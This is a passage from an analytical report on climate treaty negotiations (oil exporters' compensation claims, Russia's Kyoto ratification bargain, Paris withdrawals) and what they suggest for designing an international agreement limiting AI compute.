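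| European Union | 27 states that negotiate as one | a joint target, which they divide among themselves | Poland burns coal, France relies on nuclear power |
| Umbrella Group | rich countries outside the EU, such as Japan, Canada, Australia and Norway | at Kyoto, a wish to buy cheap cuts abroad | Norway and Canada export oil and gas, Japan imports nearly all of its supply |
| Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) | about 40 island and low-lying states | tiny emissions, great danger from rising seas | Trinidad and Tobago exports gas, Guyana exports oil |
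| Group of 77 (G77) and China | more than 130 developing countries | no Kyoto targets, and a claim on rich countries' money | oil exporters, oil importers and small islands |
| BASIC | Brazil, South Africa, India, China | large economies under pressure to accept limits | Brazil has ample hydropower, the others rely on coal |
| Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC) | China, India, Saudi Arabia and others | insistence that rich countries do more | China and India buy oil, Saudi Arabia sells it |
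| Arab Group | 22 Arab states | many depend on oil and gas exports | Jordan and Morocco import most of their fuel |
| OPEC | oil-exporting states, which act mainly through other groups | lower income when the world burns less oil | Kuwait is rich, Nigeria is poor |

Most of the groups follow region, income or the 1992 Convention's division between rich and poor countries. If cost alone decided membership, Norway, Canada and Saudi Arabia would bargain together, and India would be on the opposite side from Saudi Arabia. OPEC is the clearest example of a group based on cost, while the danger from rising seas unites AOSIS. BASIC also has a basis in cost, since its members formed the group in 2009 in response to growing pressure on large developing countries, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site.

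Cost may still determine what a government asks for within its group. Genovese found that the emissions and trade of a country's industries helped predict its position. A country with a strong interest can also lead a group whose other members care less. UNFCCC (2026) lists an adviser at the Saudi energy ministry as chair of the Arab Group, although several Arab states would save money if oil became cheaper.

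### Islands and oil exporters in the Group of 77

The widest gap in costs is within the Group of 77. Saudi Arabia loses income if other countries burn less oil, while Tuvalu, most of which lies only a few metres above the sea, could lose much of its land if they don't.

Small island states and oil exporters have disagreed since the first climate conference, in Berlin in 1995. The islands had proposed that industrialised countries cut their emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. The oil exporters objected to new limits, and about 70 other developing countries, led by India, wrote a common position without the exporters. In Paris in 2015, the islands wanted a goal of 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia blocked references to a UN report in favour of this goal over 2°C, according to Mandel and Montague's (2015) article *Is Saudi Arabia The Big Bad Wolf Of The Paris Climate Talks?* for the campaigning website DeSmog.

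The islands stay in the Group of 77 (G77) because its members agree on other matters, above all that rich countries should pay more. In 2022 the group united to win a fund for poor countries damaged by climate disasters. VOA reported that Jennifer Allan of the International Institute for Sustainable Development called such unity rare. The G77 does not negotiate as one when the smaller groups within it can't agree, according to Devex's *What are the main factions at COP and what do they want?*. The islands then speak through AOSIS and often side with the EU.

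Negotiating groups disagreed several times at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. One dispute concerned a programme of talks on cutting emissions faster. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), the EU and a group of Latin American countries wanted to link it closely to the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The Arab Group and Russia refused, and the parties could not agree to continue the programme (Chatterjee (2026), in *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme*). In another dispute, AOSIS and the least developed countries joined the EU, Britain and Canada in asking for national pledges that outsiders could measure and compare. China, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC), opposed new requirements, and the Arab and African groups also stressed each country's right to design its own pledge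 (Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*).

The largest dispute defeated the conference's main political statement. Saudi Arabia insisted that the statement must not mention fossil fuels and should promote carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of power stations and factories. The EU and many vulnerable states refused any text that did not mention fossil fuels. When a late draft still left them out, Tuvalu's climate minister said, "It seems like we are negotiating with the Saudis", according to MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026), a Reuters report. At least 32 countries rejected the final draft, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026).

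The numbers on each side are in doubt. Reuters reported that around 130 countries had backed a letter demanding a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) dispute this in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy organisation critical of rich countries. They count more than 100 developing countries in the groups that did not support the demand. Together, the two figures exceed the number of countries in the talks. Some states may have backed the letter while a group they belong to opposed it, so a group's statement is weak evidence of what each member wants.

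### From Article 4.8 to the Katowice committee

The oil exporters secured the legal basis of their claim before any country had a binding target. Article 4.8 of the 1992 Convention requires parties to give "full consideration" to actions, including funding and insurance, that would help developing countries harmed by climate change or by other countries' climate policies. UN negotiators call these policies "response measures". The article's list of countries that deserve attention includes both small islands and countries that depend heavily on income from fossil fuels.

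Because one article covers both kinds of harm, exporters could insist that negotiators deal with them together. An island state that wanted money for sea walls then had to wait while delegates argued about lost oil income.

During the Kyoto negotiations, OPEC members asked for a compensation fund, but industrialised countries refused, and the exporters settled for two weaker promises. Articles 2.3 and 3.14 of the protocol require industrialised countries to "strive" to cut their emissions in ways that minimise harm to developing countries. Article 3.14 also requires the parties to consider funding, insurance and technology transfer. Neither article specifies an amount of money, and a country that strives to minimise harm but fails does not break the treaty.

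| Year | Step | What it gave the exporters |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Article 4.8 of the Convention | "full consideration" of their needs |
| 1997 | Articles 2.3 and 3.14 of Kyoto | a promise to "strive" to limit harm |
| 2001 | Special Climate Change Fund | a funding line for economic diversification |
| 2010–2011 | Forum on response measures | regular meetings and a work programme |
| 2015 | Article 4.15 of the Paris Agreement | a duty on all parties to take their concerns into account |
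| 2018 | Katowice committee | a standing body of 14 experts |
| 2025 | Decision at COP30 in Belém, Brazil | a workplan to 2030 and yearly dialogues |
| 2026 | COP31 in Antalya | no agreement on the forum |

The fund created in 2001 came closest to compensating the oil exporters. One of its four purposes was to help countries that depend on fossil fuels develop other industries. Donors paid for adaptation and technology projects but gave nothing for diversification.

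The exporters did much better on procedure. The forum and the Katowice committee keep the subject on the agenda every year. In 2025, governments affirmed a plan of 17 activities spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, and scheduled a two-day dialogue for each year from 2026 to 2029. The work is modest, and the decision published by the UNFCCC contains no payment for lost exports. For 2026 it lists workshops, case studies and sessions to "build awareness", all of which depend on the secretariat finding the money.

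Even this work was disputed in 2026. Negotiators left response measures unresolved at their June meeting in Bonn, according to E3G's *From Bonn and London to Antalya*. Kung (2026) reported in *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks* that disagreement over the same subject helped delay the session that closed the first week in Antalya. The conference then ended without a decision on the forum, though the plan that governments had affirmed a year earlier still runs to 2030.

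The subject has also gained new supporters. The 2025 decision covers the "cross-border impacts" of climate policy in general, including the effects of one country's carbon charges on another's steel or cement. China and India have more reason to care about these effects than about Saudi oil income, so the forum would probably continue even if the exporters lost interest.

### What the exporters stood to lose

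Economists estimated the exporters' losses by comparing forecasts of their oil revenue with and without Kyoto. A carbon price in importing countries reduces how much oil they buy and the price the seller receives. For example, an exporter that sells 10 million barrels a day at $20 earns $200 million a day. If the treaty lowers its sales by 5 per cent and the price by 10 per cent, it earns 0.95 × 0.90 × $200 million = $171 million, which is 14.5 per cent less.

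In 2001 the IPCC compared six models of Kyoto's effect on exporters.

| Model | What it measured | Without emissions trading | With trading among industrialised countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Cubed | oil revenue | −25% | −13% |
| OPEC's model | OPEC revenue | −17% | −10% |
| CLIMOX | revenue of some exporters | not reported | −10% |
| GREEN | real income | −3% | "substantially reduced loss" |
| MS-MRT | welfare | −1.39% | −1.15% |
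| GTEM | GDP | −0.2% | less than −0.05% |

The range is less extreme than it looks because the models measured different things. If oil brings in two-fifths of a country's income, a 25 per cent fall in oil revenue lowers that income by 10 per cent. The models also covered different countries. GTEM's exporters were Mexico and Indonesia, which had large economies outside oil, while G-Cubed covered OPEC. The loss was smaller with trading than without it in every model that reported both cases, because many of the cheaper cuts that trading allowed were in coal.

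In 1999, OPEC's research director warned that its members would lose $23 billion a year if rich countries met their Kyoto targets through carbon taxes (Oil & Gas Journal, *OGJ Newsletter*, 1999).

Barnett, Dessai and Webber (2004), in *Will OPEC lose from the Kyoto Protocol?*, examined the assumptions behind such forecasts and concluded that OPEC would probably lose, but less than the models predicted, and that some members would lose much more than others. Several factors should reduce the loss. Countries without targets buy more oil when it gets cheaper. OPEC members can hold back output to support the price, and because they pump some of the world's cheapest oil, a lower price drives out costlier rivals first. The treaty also turned out weaker than the modellers had assumed. The highest estimates included cuts by the United States and Australia, according to the IPCC's *11.7.5.2 Effect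 of mitigation on oil prices and oil exporters’ revenues*, but the United States never joined.

Oil prices then rose from an average below $20 a barrel in 1999 to more than $140 in July 2008. The rise made it hard for exporters to ask for money, because their income was at a record high and the loss existed only by comparison with a forecast. The models could still have been right, since prices might have risen further without Kyoto.

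### A grievance and a means of delay

The exporters' claim for compensation has a fair basis. When importing countries tax oil, they can take part of the exporters' profit. *A Strategic Trade and Environmental Policy Argument for the Kyoto Protocol* (Yu, 2001) analyses this effect. Suppose oil costs $30 a barrel and importers add a $10 tax. If buyers then pay $34 and sellers receive $24, the importing governments collect $10 a barrel, of which $6 comes from exporters who did not choose the policy. *Climate Change Policies* (2004), an article on trade and climate law, calls the exporters' concern legitimate.

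Saudi officials expressed the same concern in private. Climate Action Network's *Saudi Arabia, Wikileaks and Climate Diplomacy* (2010) quotes a leaked cable in which a US ambassador reported that they feared a treaty would cut the country's income just as it faced large costs to diversify its economy. Private remarks are usually better evidence than speeches, although officials speaking to an American diplomat also had reason to stress their losses.

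Saudi Arabia still depends on oil, which brought in 446 billion riyals ($119 billion), or 52 per cent of the government's income, in the first nine months of 2026. A regional war had damaged tourism and other new industries, and the International Monetary Fund expected the economy to shrink by 3.3 per cent that year (Muser Press' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026), an AFP report). Still, non-oil activities had grown from 45 per cent of the economy in 2016 to 55 per cent in 2025, without compensation from abroad.

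The case for paying all exporters is weaker. OPEC members limit their output to raise the price of oil, and they have never compensated poor importing countries for the higher price. Cheaper oil would also help most members of the Group of 77. Kuwait was richer per person than some of the countries that would have had to pay. Nigeria had a better case. The unequal losses that Barnett and colleagues expected would have justified helping a few poor exporters.

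Other researchers saw the claim as part of an effort to prevent agreement. *Striving for No* (Depledge, 2008) used Saudi Arabia as an example to argue that a delegation may take part in talks in order to obstruct a deal, although scholars usually assume that negotiators want one. *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), by CSSN, a network of social scientists, found that Saudi Arabia had tried to slow the talks since the 1990s and that disputing climate science was a core part of its strategy. *Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar* (Luomi, 2009) counted compensation as one of four pillars of the Saudi position, which also included protecting oil revenue and avoiding commitments. In 2009, non-profit groups from 18 developing countries called on Saudi Arabia to stop obstructing the talks, according to Inside Climate News' *Groups in 18 Poor Nations Protest Saudi Arabia’s Obstructionism at Climate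 Talks*.

A government that mainly wanted compensation would probably name a price and drop its objections once others paid. Nobody made the exporters a serious offer, so this was never tested directly. Their other conduct fits a desire for delay better than a desire for compensation. Saudi Arabia disputed the science of global warming, which it did not need to do to ask for compensation. In Antalya it fought over the wording of a political statement that would not have required anyone to buy less oil. A year earlier, it had led the move to postpone a charge on emissions from shipping.

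Delay is also worth more to Saudi Arabia than any compensation it could realistically expect. At the early 2026 rate, its government earns about $159 billion a year from oil. If climate policy would eventually cut that by a tenth, each year of delay is worth about $16 billion. Saudi Arabia's grievance and its obstruction therefore both come from its interest in protecting oil revenue. Because its claim for compensation has a basis in the treaty, its negotiators have a respectable way to pursue both.

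In 2008, Depledge considered whether Saudi Arabia might be moving beyond obstruction. The collapse of the talks in Antalya suggests that it had not, though Saudi Arabia was not solely responsible. The EU was also unwilling to compromise, and the United States, which had helped broker earlier deals, sent no delegation.

### Suppliers of chips and electricity

In an agreement to limit AI, countries that sell chips, power or data-centre capacity would be in the oil exporters' position. Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building data centres to sell computing abroad. A compute cap would cut their sales even if they had no frontier developers, and they could reasonably ask the countries that wanted the cap to pay. If the climate talks are a guide, these claims would continue after any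 compensation was paid. The oil exporters received no money for diversification from the 2001 fund, and their claim was still delaying negotiations a quarter of a century later. A payment for one year's lost chip sales would not cover the next year's loss, and a treaty that acknowledged the losses without fixing a sum and an end date would give suppliers a reason to raise compensation again at every meeting.

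## What Russia was given for ratifying Kyoto

Once the United States had refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Between 1997 and 2004, other governments gave Russia a lenient emissions target, extra credit for its forests and a concession on trade in return for joining, even though the treaty did not require it to cut emissions. The oil exporters never received compensation, partly because the treaty did not need their ratification to take effect.

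### How Russia came to hold a veto

Under Article 25, the protocol needed ratification by 55 states to enter into force, including Annex I countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Iceland's ratification brought the number of states to 55 on 23 May 2002. The emissions condition was harder to meet because the United States and Russia together produced more than half of the group's total. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya's *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol* gives their shares as 36.1 and 17.4 per cent respectively.

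| Annex I countries that ratify | Share of 1990 emissions | Above 55 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| all except Russia | 82.6% | yes |
| all except the United States | 63.9% | yes |
| all except the United States and Russia | 46.5% | no |

While the United States was expected to join, Russia could not stop the treaty. After President Bush rejected it in March 2001, the other countries had only 8.9 percentage points to spare, so any country with a larger share could block it. Japan's share, about 8.5 per cent, was slightly too small to do so until Australia's refusal removed another 2 points. But Japan ratified in 2002, leaving Russia as the only undecided country whose ratification was essential. Russia could now bargain with governments that had already committed themselves and did not want the treaty to fail.

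The 17.4 per cent is Russia's share of emissions from Annex I countries, the only countries in the table published with the *Kyoto Protocol* for applying the entry rule. McLean and Stone mistakenly describe it as Russia's share of world greenhouse gas emissions. Russia emitted about 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide in 2003, so the entry rule gave it far more power over the treaty than its emissions alone would have justified.

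### Allowances for emissions that had already gone

Russia's target was its 1990 emissions level, but its emissions were 38 per cent below that level in 1999 and still 30 per cent below it in 2004. The gap gave Russia surplus allowances to sell, which critics called "hot air". Douma and Ratsiborinskaya suggest that Russians probably saw the allowances as compensation for a humiliating economic collapse.

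The surplus was large. A 30 per cent fall in a country with 17.4 per cent of the group's emissions is about 5 per cent of the group's total, roughly the average cut that Kyoto required. McLean and Stone estimate the surplus at 520 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year under the terms agreed at Kyoto. At the median carbon price in the Stanford models with trading, or about $19 per tonne of carbon dioxide, it would have been worth about $10 billion a year.

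Russia had no veto in 1997, so this first concession was not a response to one. By the time the parties met in Marrakesh in late 2001 to settle the treaty's detailed rules, the United States had left, and every delegation could work out that the treaty now needed Russia to take effect. Russia asked for a second concession, a higher limit on the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. One draft decision, in UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), set the limit at 25 million tonnes of carbon a year, and another UNFCCC draft set it at 33 million. The parties adopted the higher figure, which nearly doubled Russia's earlier credit and is equal to about 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to McLean and Stone, this raised Russia's effective target to 105 per cent of its 1990 emissions and its estimated surplus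 to 615 million tonnes a year.

The extra allowances that governments gave Russia at Marrakesh added to a surplus it already had, and they were worth less than they appeared because the United States, the largest expected buyer, had withdrawn. McLean and Stone estimated that the United States would have exceeded its Kyoto target by about 1,270 million tonnes a year, more than twice Russia's original surplus. Their figures imply that, without American demand, the other countries with targets would together have held allowances for several hundred million tonnes more than they needed. The price would then have fallen towards zero unless sellers held allowances back or saved them for later.

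In *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe* (April 2004), the economist Anders Åslund still predicted that Russia could earn "billions of dollars" from its quotas. The one deal that McLean and Stone describe was much smaller. In June 2005 Denmark agreed to invest €20 million in modernising two Russian power plants, which was expected to cut their emissions by over a million tonnes. Denmark was paying for new cuts, so even this money did not come from Russia selling its surplus quotas. Russia also adopted its rules for such projects two years late, in May 2007.

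### The bargain with the European Union

Russia had the forest credit by the end of 2001 but did not ratify for another three years. In September 2002 Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov promised ratification "in the very near future", while a deputy economy minister complained that Russia had no economic interest in the treaty. A year later, President Vladimir Putin opened a climate conference in Moscow without giving a date for ratification.

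Russia meanwhile wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the EU could block its entry. The EU's main demand was that Russia raise its domestic gas prices to world levels, because cheap gas gave Russian manufacturers an unfair advantage. In January 2004 Günter Verheugen, a European commissioner, told a German parliamentary committee that Russia seemed to want easier terms of entry in return for ratifying Kyoto. Åslund recommended the same exchange in April.

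The two sides reached a deal at a summit in Moscow on 21 May 2004. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) gives the terms:

- The EU supported Russia's entry to the WTO and dropped its demand for world-level gas prices.
- Russia promised to raise the price for industrial users from $27–28 per thousand cubic metres to $49–57 by 2010. Western European countries were paying $110 for Russian gas at the time of the deal.
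- Russia offered independent companies access to its pipelines, but the state-controlled company Gazprom kept its monopoly on gas exports.

The EU settled for a promised increase of between 10 and 13 per cent a year. Six weeks earlier, the economist Åslund had suggested about 20 per cent a year for five or six years as a natural compromise, even though he largely took Russia's side and thought the EU had a weak case for its demand.

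At the summit Putin said the EU's concessions could only improve Russia's attitude to Kyoto, and promised, "We will accelerate our efforts to ratify this protocol." He gave no date and said Russia still had concerns. The government sent the treaty to parliament in October. The lower house, the Duma, approved it on 22 October by 334 votes to 73, and the upper house approved it five days later by 139 to 1. Russia notified the United Nations on 18 November, and the protocol entered into force 90 days later.

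McLean and Stone point out that raising Russian gas prices to world levels would have reduced Russia's emissions much more than joining Kyoto did. The EU had dropped its demand for that increase to save the treaty. Doing so still made sense if the treaty led other countries to cut emissions, or if the EU could not have secured the increase anyway.

Russia did not get its own reward, WTO membership, until August 2012. It first had to reach agreements with the United States, China and other members.

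### Why Putin ratified

The allowances explain why ratification cost Russia little, but not why it happened when it did. Russia had known since the end of 2001 how many allowances it would get, and the number did not rise in 2004, when it ratified. The loss of American demand may even have encouraged delay, since it made Russia's surplus allowances less valuable and gave it a reason to seek compensation elsewhere.

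The trade deal fits the timing much better. Verheugen and Åslund described the exchange before it took place, Putin linked the two subjects himself, and ratification followed within months. RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support* reports that most analysts saw the same connection, and cites a Russian political analyst who claimed that the two sides had agreed on the exchange in advance. Some doubt remains because the gas dispute was part of a six-year negotiation that might have ended in a compromise without Kyoto, and Putin may have exaggerated his concession when he publicly linked the two subjects. But nothing else in the record explains as well why Russia ratified in 2004.

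After considering economic and international explanations, Buchner and Dall'Olio (2004), in *Russia*, examined the people and groups inside the country who influenced the decision. They concluded that the president had played the key role. The events of that autumn support this conclusion. On 1 October the chairman of the Duma's foreign affairs committee said that parliament could not finish before the end of the year, and another committee chairman did not expect a result before spring. On 12 October Putin said he hoped Canada's support for ratification would help the debate in parliament. The Duma's committees then endorsed the treaty one after another, and the full house approved it ten days after his remark.

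Putin's control explains how Russia could ratify so quickly, but not why he chose to. It also made the bargain possible, because the EU could deal with one man who could deliver what he promised. President Clinton, by contrast, wanted a climate treaty but could not win the Senate's support. In Putnam's terms, Putin had a wide "win-set", meaning that he could get many different deals ratified at home, so he could not honestly claim that parliament limited what he could accept. His leverage came from the treaty's entry-into-force rule and his willingness to wait.

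The loudest opponent of ratification was Putin's own economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, who compared the protocol to fascism and to Auschwitz. He argued that each percentage point of economic growth would raise Russia's carbon dioxide emissions by 2 per cent, so the treaty would condemn the country to poverty. But the Russian economy grew by 30 per cent between 1998 and 2003, and emissions did not rise by anything close to the 60 per cent his claim implied. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think such hostility was very likely part of a strategy to win concessions from the EU.

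Illarionov may still have meant what he said. He also rejected the scientific case for the treaty, as did the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and he kept attacking it after the government had decided to ratify, when the EU had already made its concession. RFE/RL's account leaves open the possibility that officials staged the debate after that decision for the public. But sincere opposition could have served Putin at least as well as feigned opposition, because he only had to let Illarionov speak, and foreign governments had reason to worry that Illarionov might win.

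### What it costs to pay in allowances

A lenient emissions target is an attractive way to persuade a country to join a treaty because no government has to fund the offer when it is made. Negotiators create extra allowances by writing a larger number into the treaty, and companies or governments that need them pay later. Because the allowances' value depends on these later buyers, negotiators can't guarantee it. Russia's allowances lost much of their value when the United States left, and no one had promised to compensate Russia for the loss.

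If the payment does keep its value, it weakens the treaty. Suppose Japan emits 100 million tonnes more than its limit and buys 100 million tonnes of surplus allowances from Russia. Both countries comply, but neither has cut its emissions. Without the sale, Japan would have had to cut 100 million tonnes. Paying for a real reduction in Russia, as Denmark did by investing in power plants, does not weaken the treaty in this way.

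Countries could also save unused allowances for the years after 2012. *Too hot to handle?* (den Elzen, Roelfsema and Slingerland, 2009), a report for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, models what would happen in 2020 if they did. It assumes that industrialised countries carry out their more ambitious pledges, and it allows for further surpluses after 2012 from lenient new targets.

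| Treatment of surplus allowances | Annex I emissions against 1990 | Carbon price per tonne of CO₂ | Net income of Russia and Ukraine | Net cost to other Annex I countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto surplus saved and sold freely | −13% | $5 | $11 billion | $14 billion |
| Kyoto surplus cancelled, new surplus sold | −19% | $15 | $19 billion | $36 billion |
| all surplus cancelled | −21% | $24 | $12 billion | $51 billion |

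Russia and Ukraine would have earned less by selling all their surplus allowances than by giving up the Kyoto surplus and selling only the new surplus. But buyers would have paid least if all the allowances had been for sale. Countries that are supposed to enforce a limit may therefore have a financial reason not to cancel the surplus.

Den Elzen and colleagues thought it would also be risky to cancel the allowances later against Russia's will, because this might drive Russia out of the next treaty and affect energy relations. They considered a compromise in which Russia would accept a stricter target and receive a reserve of allowances that it could not sell but could use if its economy grew faster than expected. The reserve would have protected Russia against the danger that Illarionov described without paying it for emissions that had already disappeared. Russia took no Kyoto target after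 2012, so the concessions had secured its participation in only one round.

### Who could hold up an AI treaty

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues has no article on entry into force, although several of its deadlines run from the date it takes effect, including the 120 days for moving chips into declared facilities. Negotiators would have to decide how many states, or which ones, must ratify first. The experience with Kyoto suggests that this choice could matter as much as the agreement's limits.

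| Entry rule | Who could block the treaty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed number of states | no single state | it could start without the United States or China |
| a fixed share of the world's AI computing power | any state whose share the others cannot do without | one refusal can make another state indispensable |
| a share recalculated after each refusal | fewer states | it could start with too little covered |
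| ratification by named states | each named state | the list may leave out a state that later becomes important |

Recalculating the threshold without the United States would have removed Russia's veto. The remaining Annex I countries had 63.9 per cent of the original emissions, so the 55 per cent threshold would have fallen to 35.1 per cent of the original total. The countries other than Russia had 46.5 per cent. But a treaty that became easier to start each time a large emitter refused would also have put less pressure on large emitters to join. A similar rule for AI could produce a pause that left out one of the two leading developers.

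Scher and colleagues come closest to the last rule in the table. They name the United States and China as the first members of the executive council and regard both as necessary participants. Each country therefore has a veto that no drafting could remove, since neither is likely to stop while the other continues. But naming them does prevent a third country from acquiring a veto by accident, as Russia did. The draft also describes a possible path in which the two governments begin with joint declarations, then exchange confidential information and test inspections, and only then conclude the full agreement with other countries. A country that held out during the early stages would have little to block.

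Some countries would have leverage under any rule for when the treaty takes effect. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. The treaty could take effect without the Netherlands, but its ban on selling chip-making machines to outsiders would then not cover that Dutch company. The Dutch government could ask for concessions in return for joining, much as Russia did, though it would also face pressure from both the United States and China.

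The American and Chinese vetoes would also last longer than Russia's. Once Kyoto was in force, Russia could no longer stop it from operating. Under the draft, every short-notice inspection and every amendment needs the consent of both countries. Either country could demand something in return each time, even if it had already received a concession for signing.

The main reward the draft offers most other countries for joining is access to AI chips. By default, chip sales between members are approved and sales to outsiders are refused. This reward does not raise the limit on training, because inspectors would check how members use the chips. Giving reluctant states a larger computing allowance, however, would repeat the mistake made at Marrakesh.

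The same rule could give China, which has faced American restrictions on buying advanced chips, a reason to join. As a member it could normally buy them, and the United States would be giving up a trade restriction to secure a signature, as the EU gave up its demand on gas prices. The offer would be worth less to China as its own chip industry grew. It would also be riskier than the EU's concession, since the chips could help China catch up quickly if it later left the agreement.

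Scher and colleagues try to limit that risk by requiring a state that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. They apply a stricter rule to chip-making equipment from the start, requiring the council's consent for every sale, even between members, so that a state cannot join, build a chip industry and leave. Russia faced nothing comparable when it declined a second Kyoto target, and it kept the EU's support for its WTO entry. A small state that depends on imported chips would probably have to accept such terms. China or the United States could refuse to give up its chips, and the other members would then have to choose between imposing sanctions, attacking its data centres and letting it leave.

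## Self-chosen pledges, withdrawals and trade penalties

A state that has joined a climate treaty can still avoid much of its cost. Governments have withdrawn before they had to make up for emissions above their targets, declined the next round of targets and, under the Paris Agreement, set themselves easy pledges. Some economists propose trade penalties to make staying outside a treaty expensive.

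### Who met the Kyoto limits

Every country still bound by its Kyoto target at the end of the first period (2008 to 2012) complied with it. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked the final emissions data for those years. Of the 36 countries that took part in full, 27 stayed within their limits without using emission units from elsewhere. The other nine, including Japan and Spain, exceeded their limits and used such units to cover the excess. Together, the 36 countries beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

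Climate policy explains little of that margin. Surplus allowances like Russia's made up about 2.2 billion tonnes of it, and favourable accounting for forests and land use another 0.4 billion. Without these, the group would have missed its target by about 0.2 billion tonnes. Its perfect compliance also partly reflects the absence of the United States and Canada, whose participation would have cut the margin by a further billion tonnes.

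Under Kyoto, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent, and lost the right to sell allowances. This penalty worked only on countries that accepted a second target. A country 100 million tonnes over its limit would owe 130 million tonnes in the next round, but in practice it could avoid the whole debt by not taking part.

### Canada leaves and three others decline

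Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced on 12 December 2011 that the country would leave the Kyoto Protocol. He said that meeting the target would cost C$14 billion, or C$1,600 per family, and that most of the money would go to foreign allowances that would do nothing for the environment. He also objected that the treaty set no limits for the United States and China. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended, and Canada never had to offset its emissions above the target.

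The sum was about 0.8 per cent of Canada's national income in 2011. Since it covered five years of excess emissions, the annual cost was closer to 0.2 per cent, less than most models had predicted for the United States. The price of emission units was also falling fast that year, so the bill might have been smaller. Kent was right about the surplus, in that many of the allowances on sale represented no new cut in emissions. But Canada faced a lump-sum payment to foreigners because its governments had put off cuts at home for a decade, and few voters would welcome such a payment, whatever its size.

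Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but refused targets for 2013 to 2020. Japan announced its refusal in December 2010, three months before the Fukushima disaster shut its nuclear plants, so the resulting rise in its costs cannot explain the decision. It argued that Kyoto bound countries with only about 27 per cent of the world's emissions. New Zealand made its pledge under the 1992 Convention instead, which carried no penalty for missing it. Cost explains Russia's refusal least well, because Russia held far more allowances than it needed, though a new target might have been stricter.

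The countries that accepted a second set of targets produced only about 15 per cent of world emissions. Canada, Japan and Russia complained that their largest competitors had no limits. Their complaints fit Rowan's finding that governments do more when their trading partners do.

### How Paris widened participation

Governments write their own pledges under the Paris Agreement, so a state that finds cuts expensive can join and pledge little instead of staying out to protect its economy. It only has to report on its pledge and submit a new one every five years.

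This design also allowed President Obama to join without a Senate vote. His administration argued that the Senate had already approved the 1992 Convention and that Paris added no binding limit on emissions. In the last hours of the conference, American lawyers noticed that the final text said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, where they had expected "should". "Shall" would have created a legal duty and weakened this argument. The French hosts corrected the word as a drafting error. Obama accepted the agreement in September 2016, and it entered into force that November, less than 11 months after its adoption, compared with seven years for Kyoto.

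Negotiators accepted shallow pledges in exchange for wide participation. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment, published in October 2026. The cuts below are relative to 2025 emissions.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut if states fully carry out their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Cut needed to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a temporary overshoot | 18% | 45% |

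The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Even if states carry out all their pledges, including those that depend on outside help, emissions in 2035 will be 16 billion tonnes above the path in the table's second row and 6 billion above a path that stays below 2°C, according to the UN summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The assessment projects warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if states keep their pledges and 2.8°C if they continue present policies (ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026)), so fulfilling the pledges would avoid about 0.2°C of warming.

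Paris may have done more than this difference suggests, because some current policies began as pledges. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. But cheaper solar and wind power would have slowed the growth even without a treaty, and the averages don't show how much of the slowdown was due to Paris.

Many governments also failed to submit required pledges. New pledges were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by that September. About two-thirds had done so by the 2026 assessment.

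### The American exits

A president can abandon an agreement that the previous one accepted alone. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but a party may not give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and must then wait another year. The country left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, and President Biden rejoined within months. The second exit was faster because the three years had already passed. Trump gave notice on 27 January 2025, and the United States left exactly a year later, according to the United Nations' official notification, *United States of America* (2025).

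The 1992 Convention has the same exit rule. The Trump administration announced in January 2026 that it would leave, the UN received formal notice on 27 February, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations' *United States of America* (2026)). The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the Convention and is the first country to announce that it will leave (Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*). This exit would be harder to reverse, because only parties to the Convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rely on the Senate's 1992 consent to rejoin or would need a new two-thirds vote.

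The UN assessment's lead author estimates that the change in American policy will add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100. Abatement costs explain these exits poorly, because Trump could have stayed in at almost no expense by replacing Biden's pledge with a trivial one. Membership brought pressure to give money to poorer countries, but each donor chose the amount. The exits look more like a rejection of the treaty's purpose than an attempt to save money. They did not start a wave of departures, though the simplest free-riding model might lead one to expect that.

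### What a penalty changes for an outsider

A trade penalty adds a third term to a state's comparison of cost and benefit, and the state joins if

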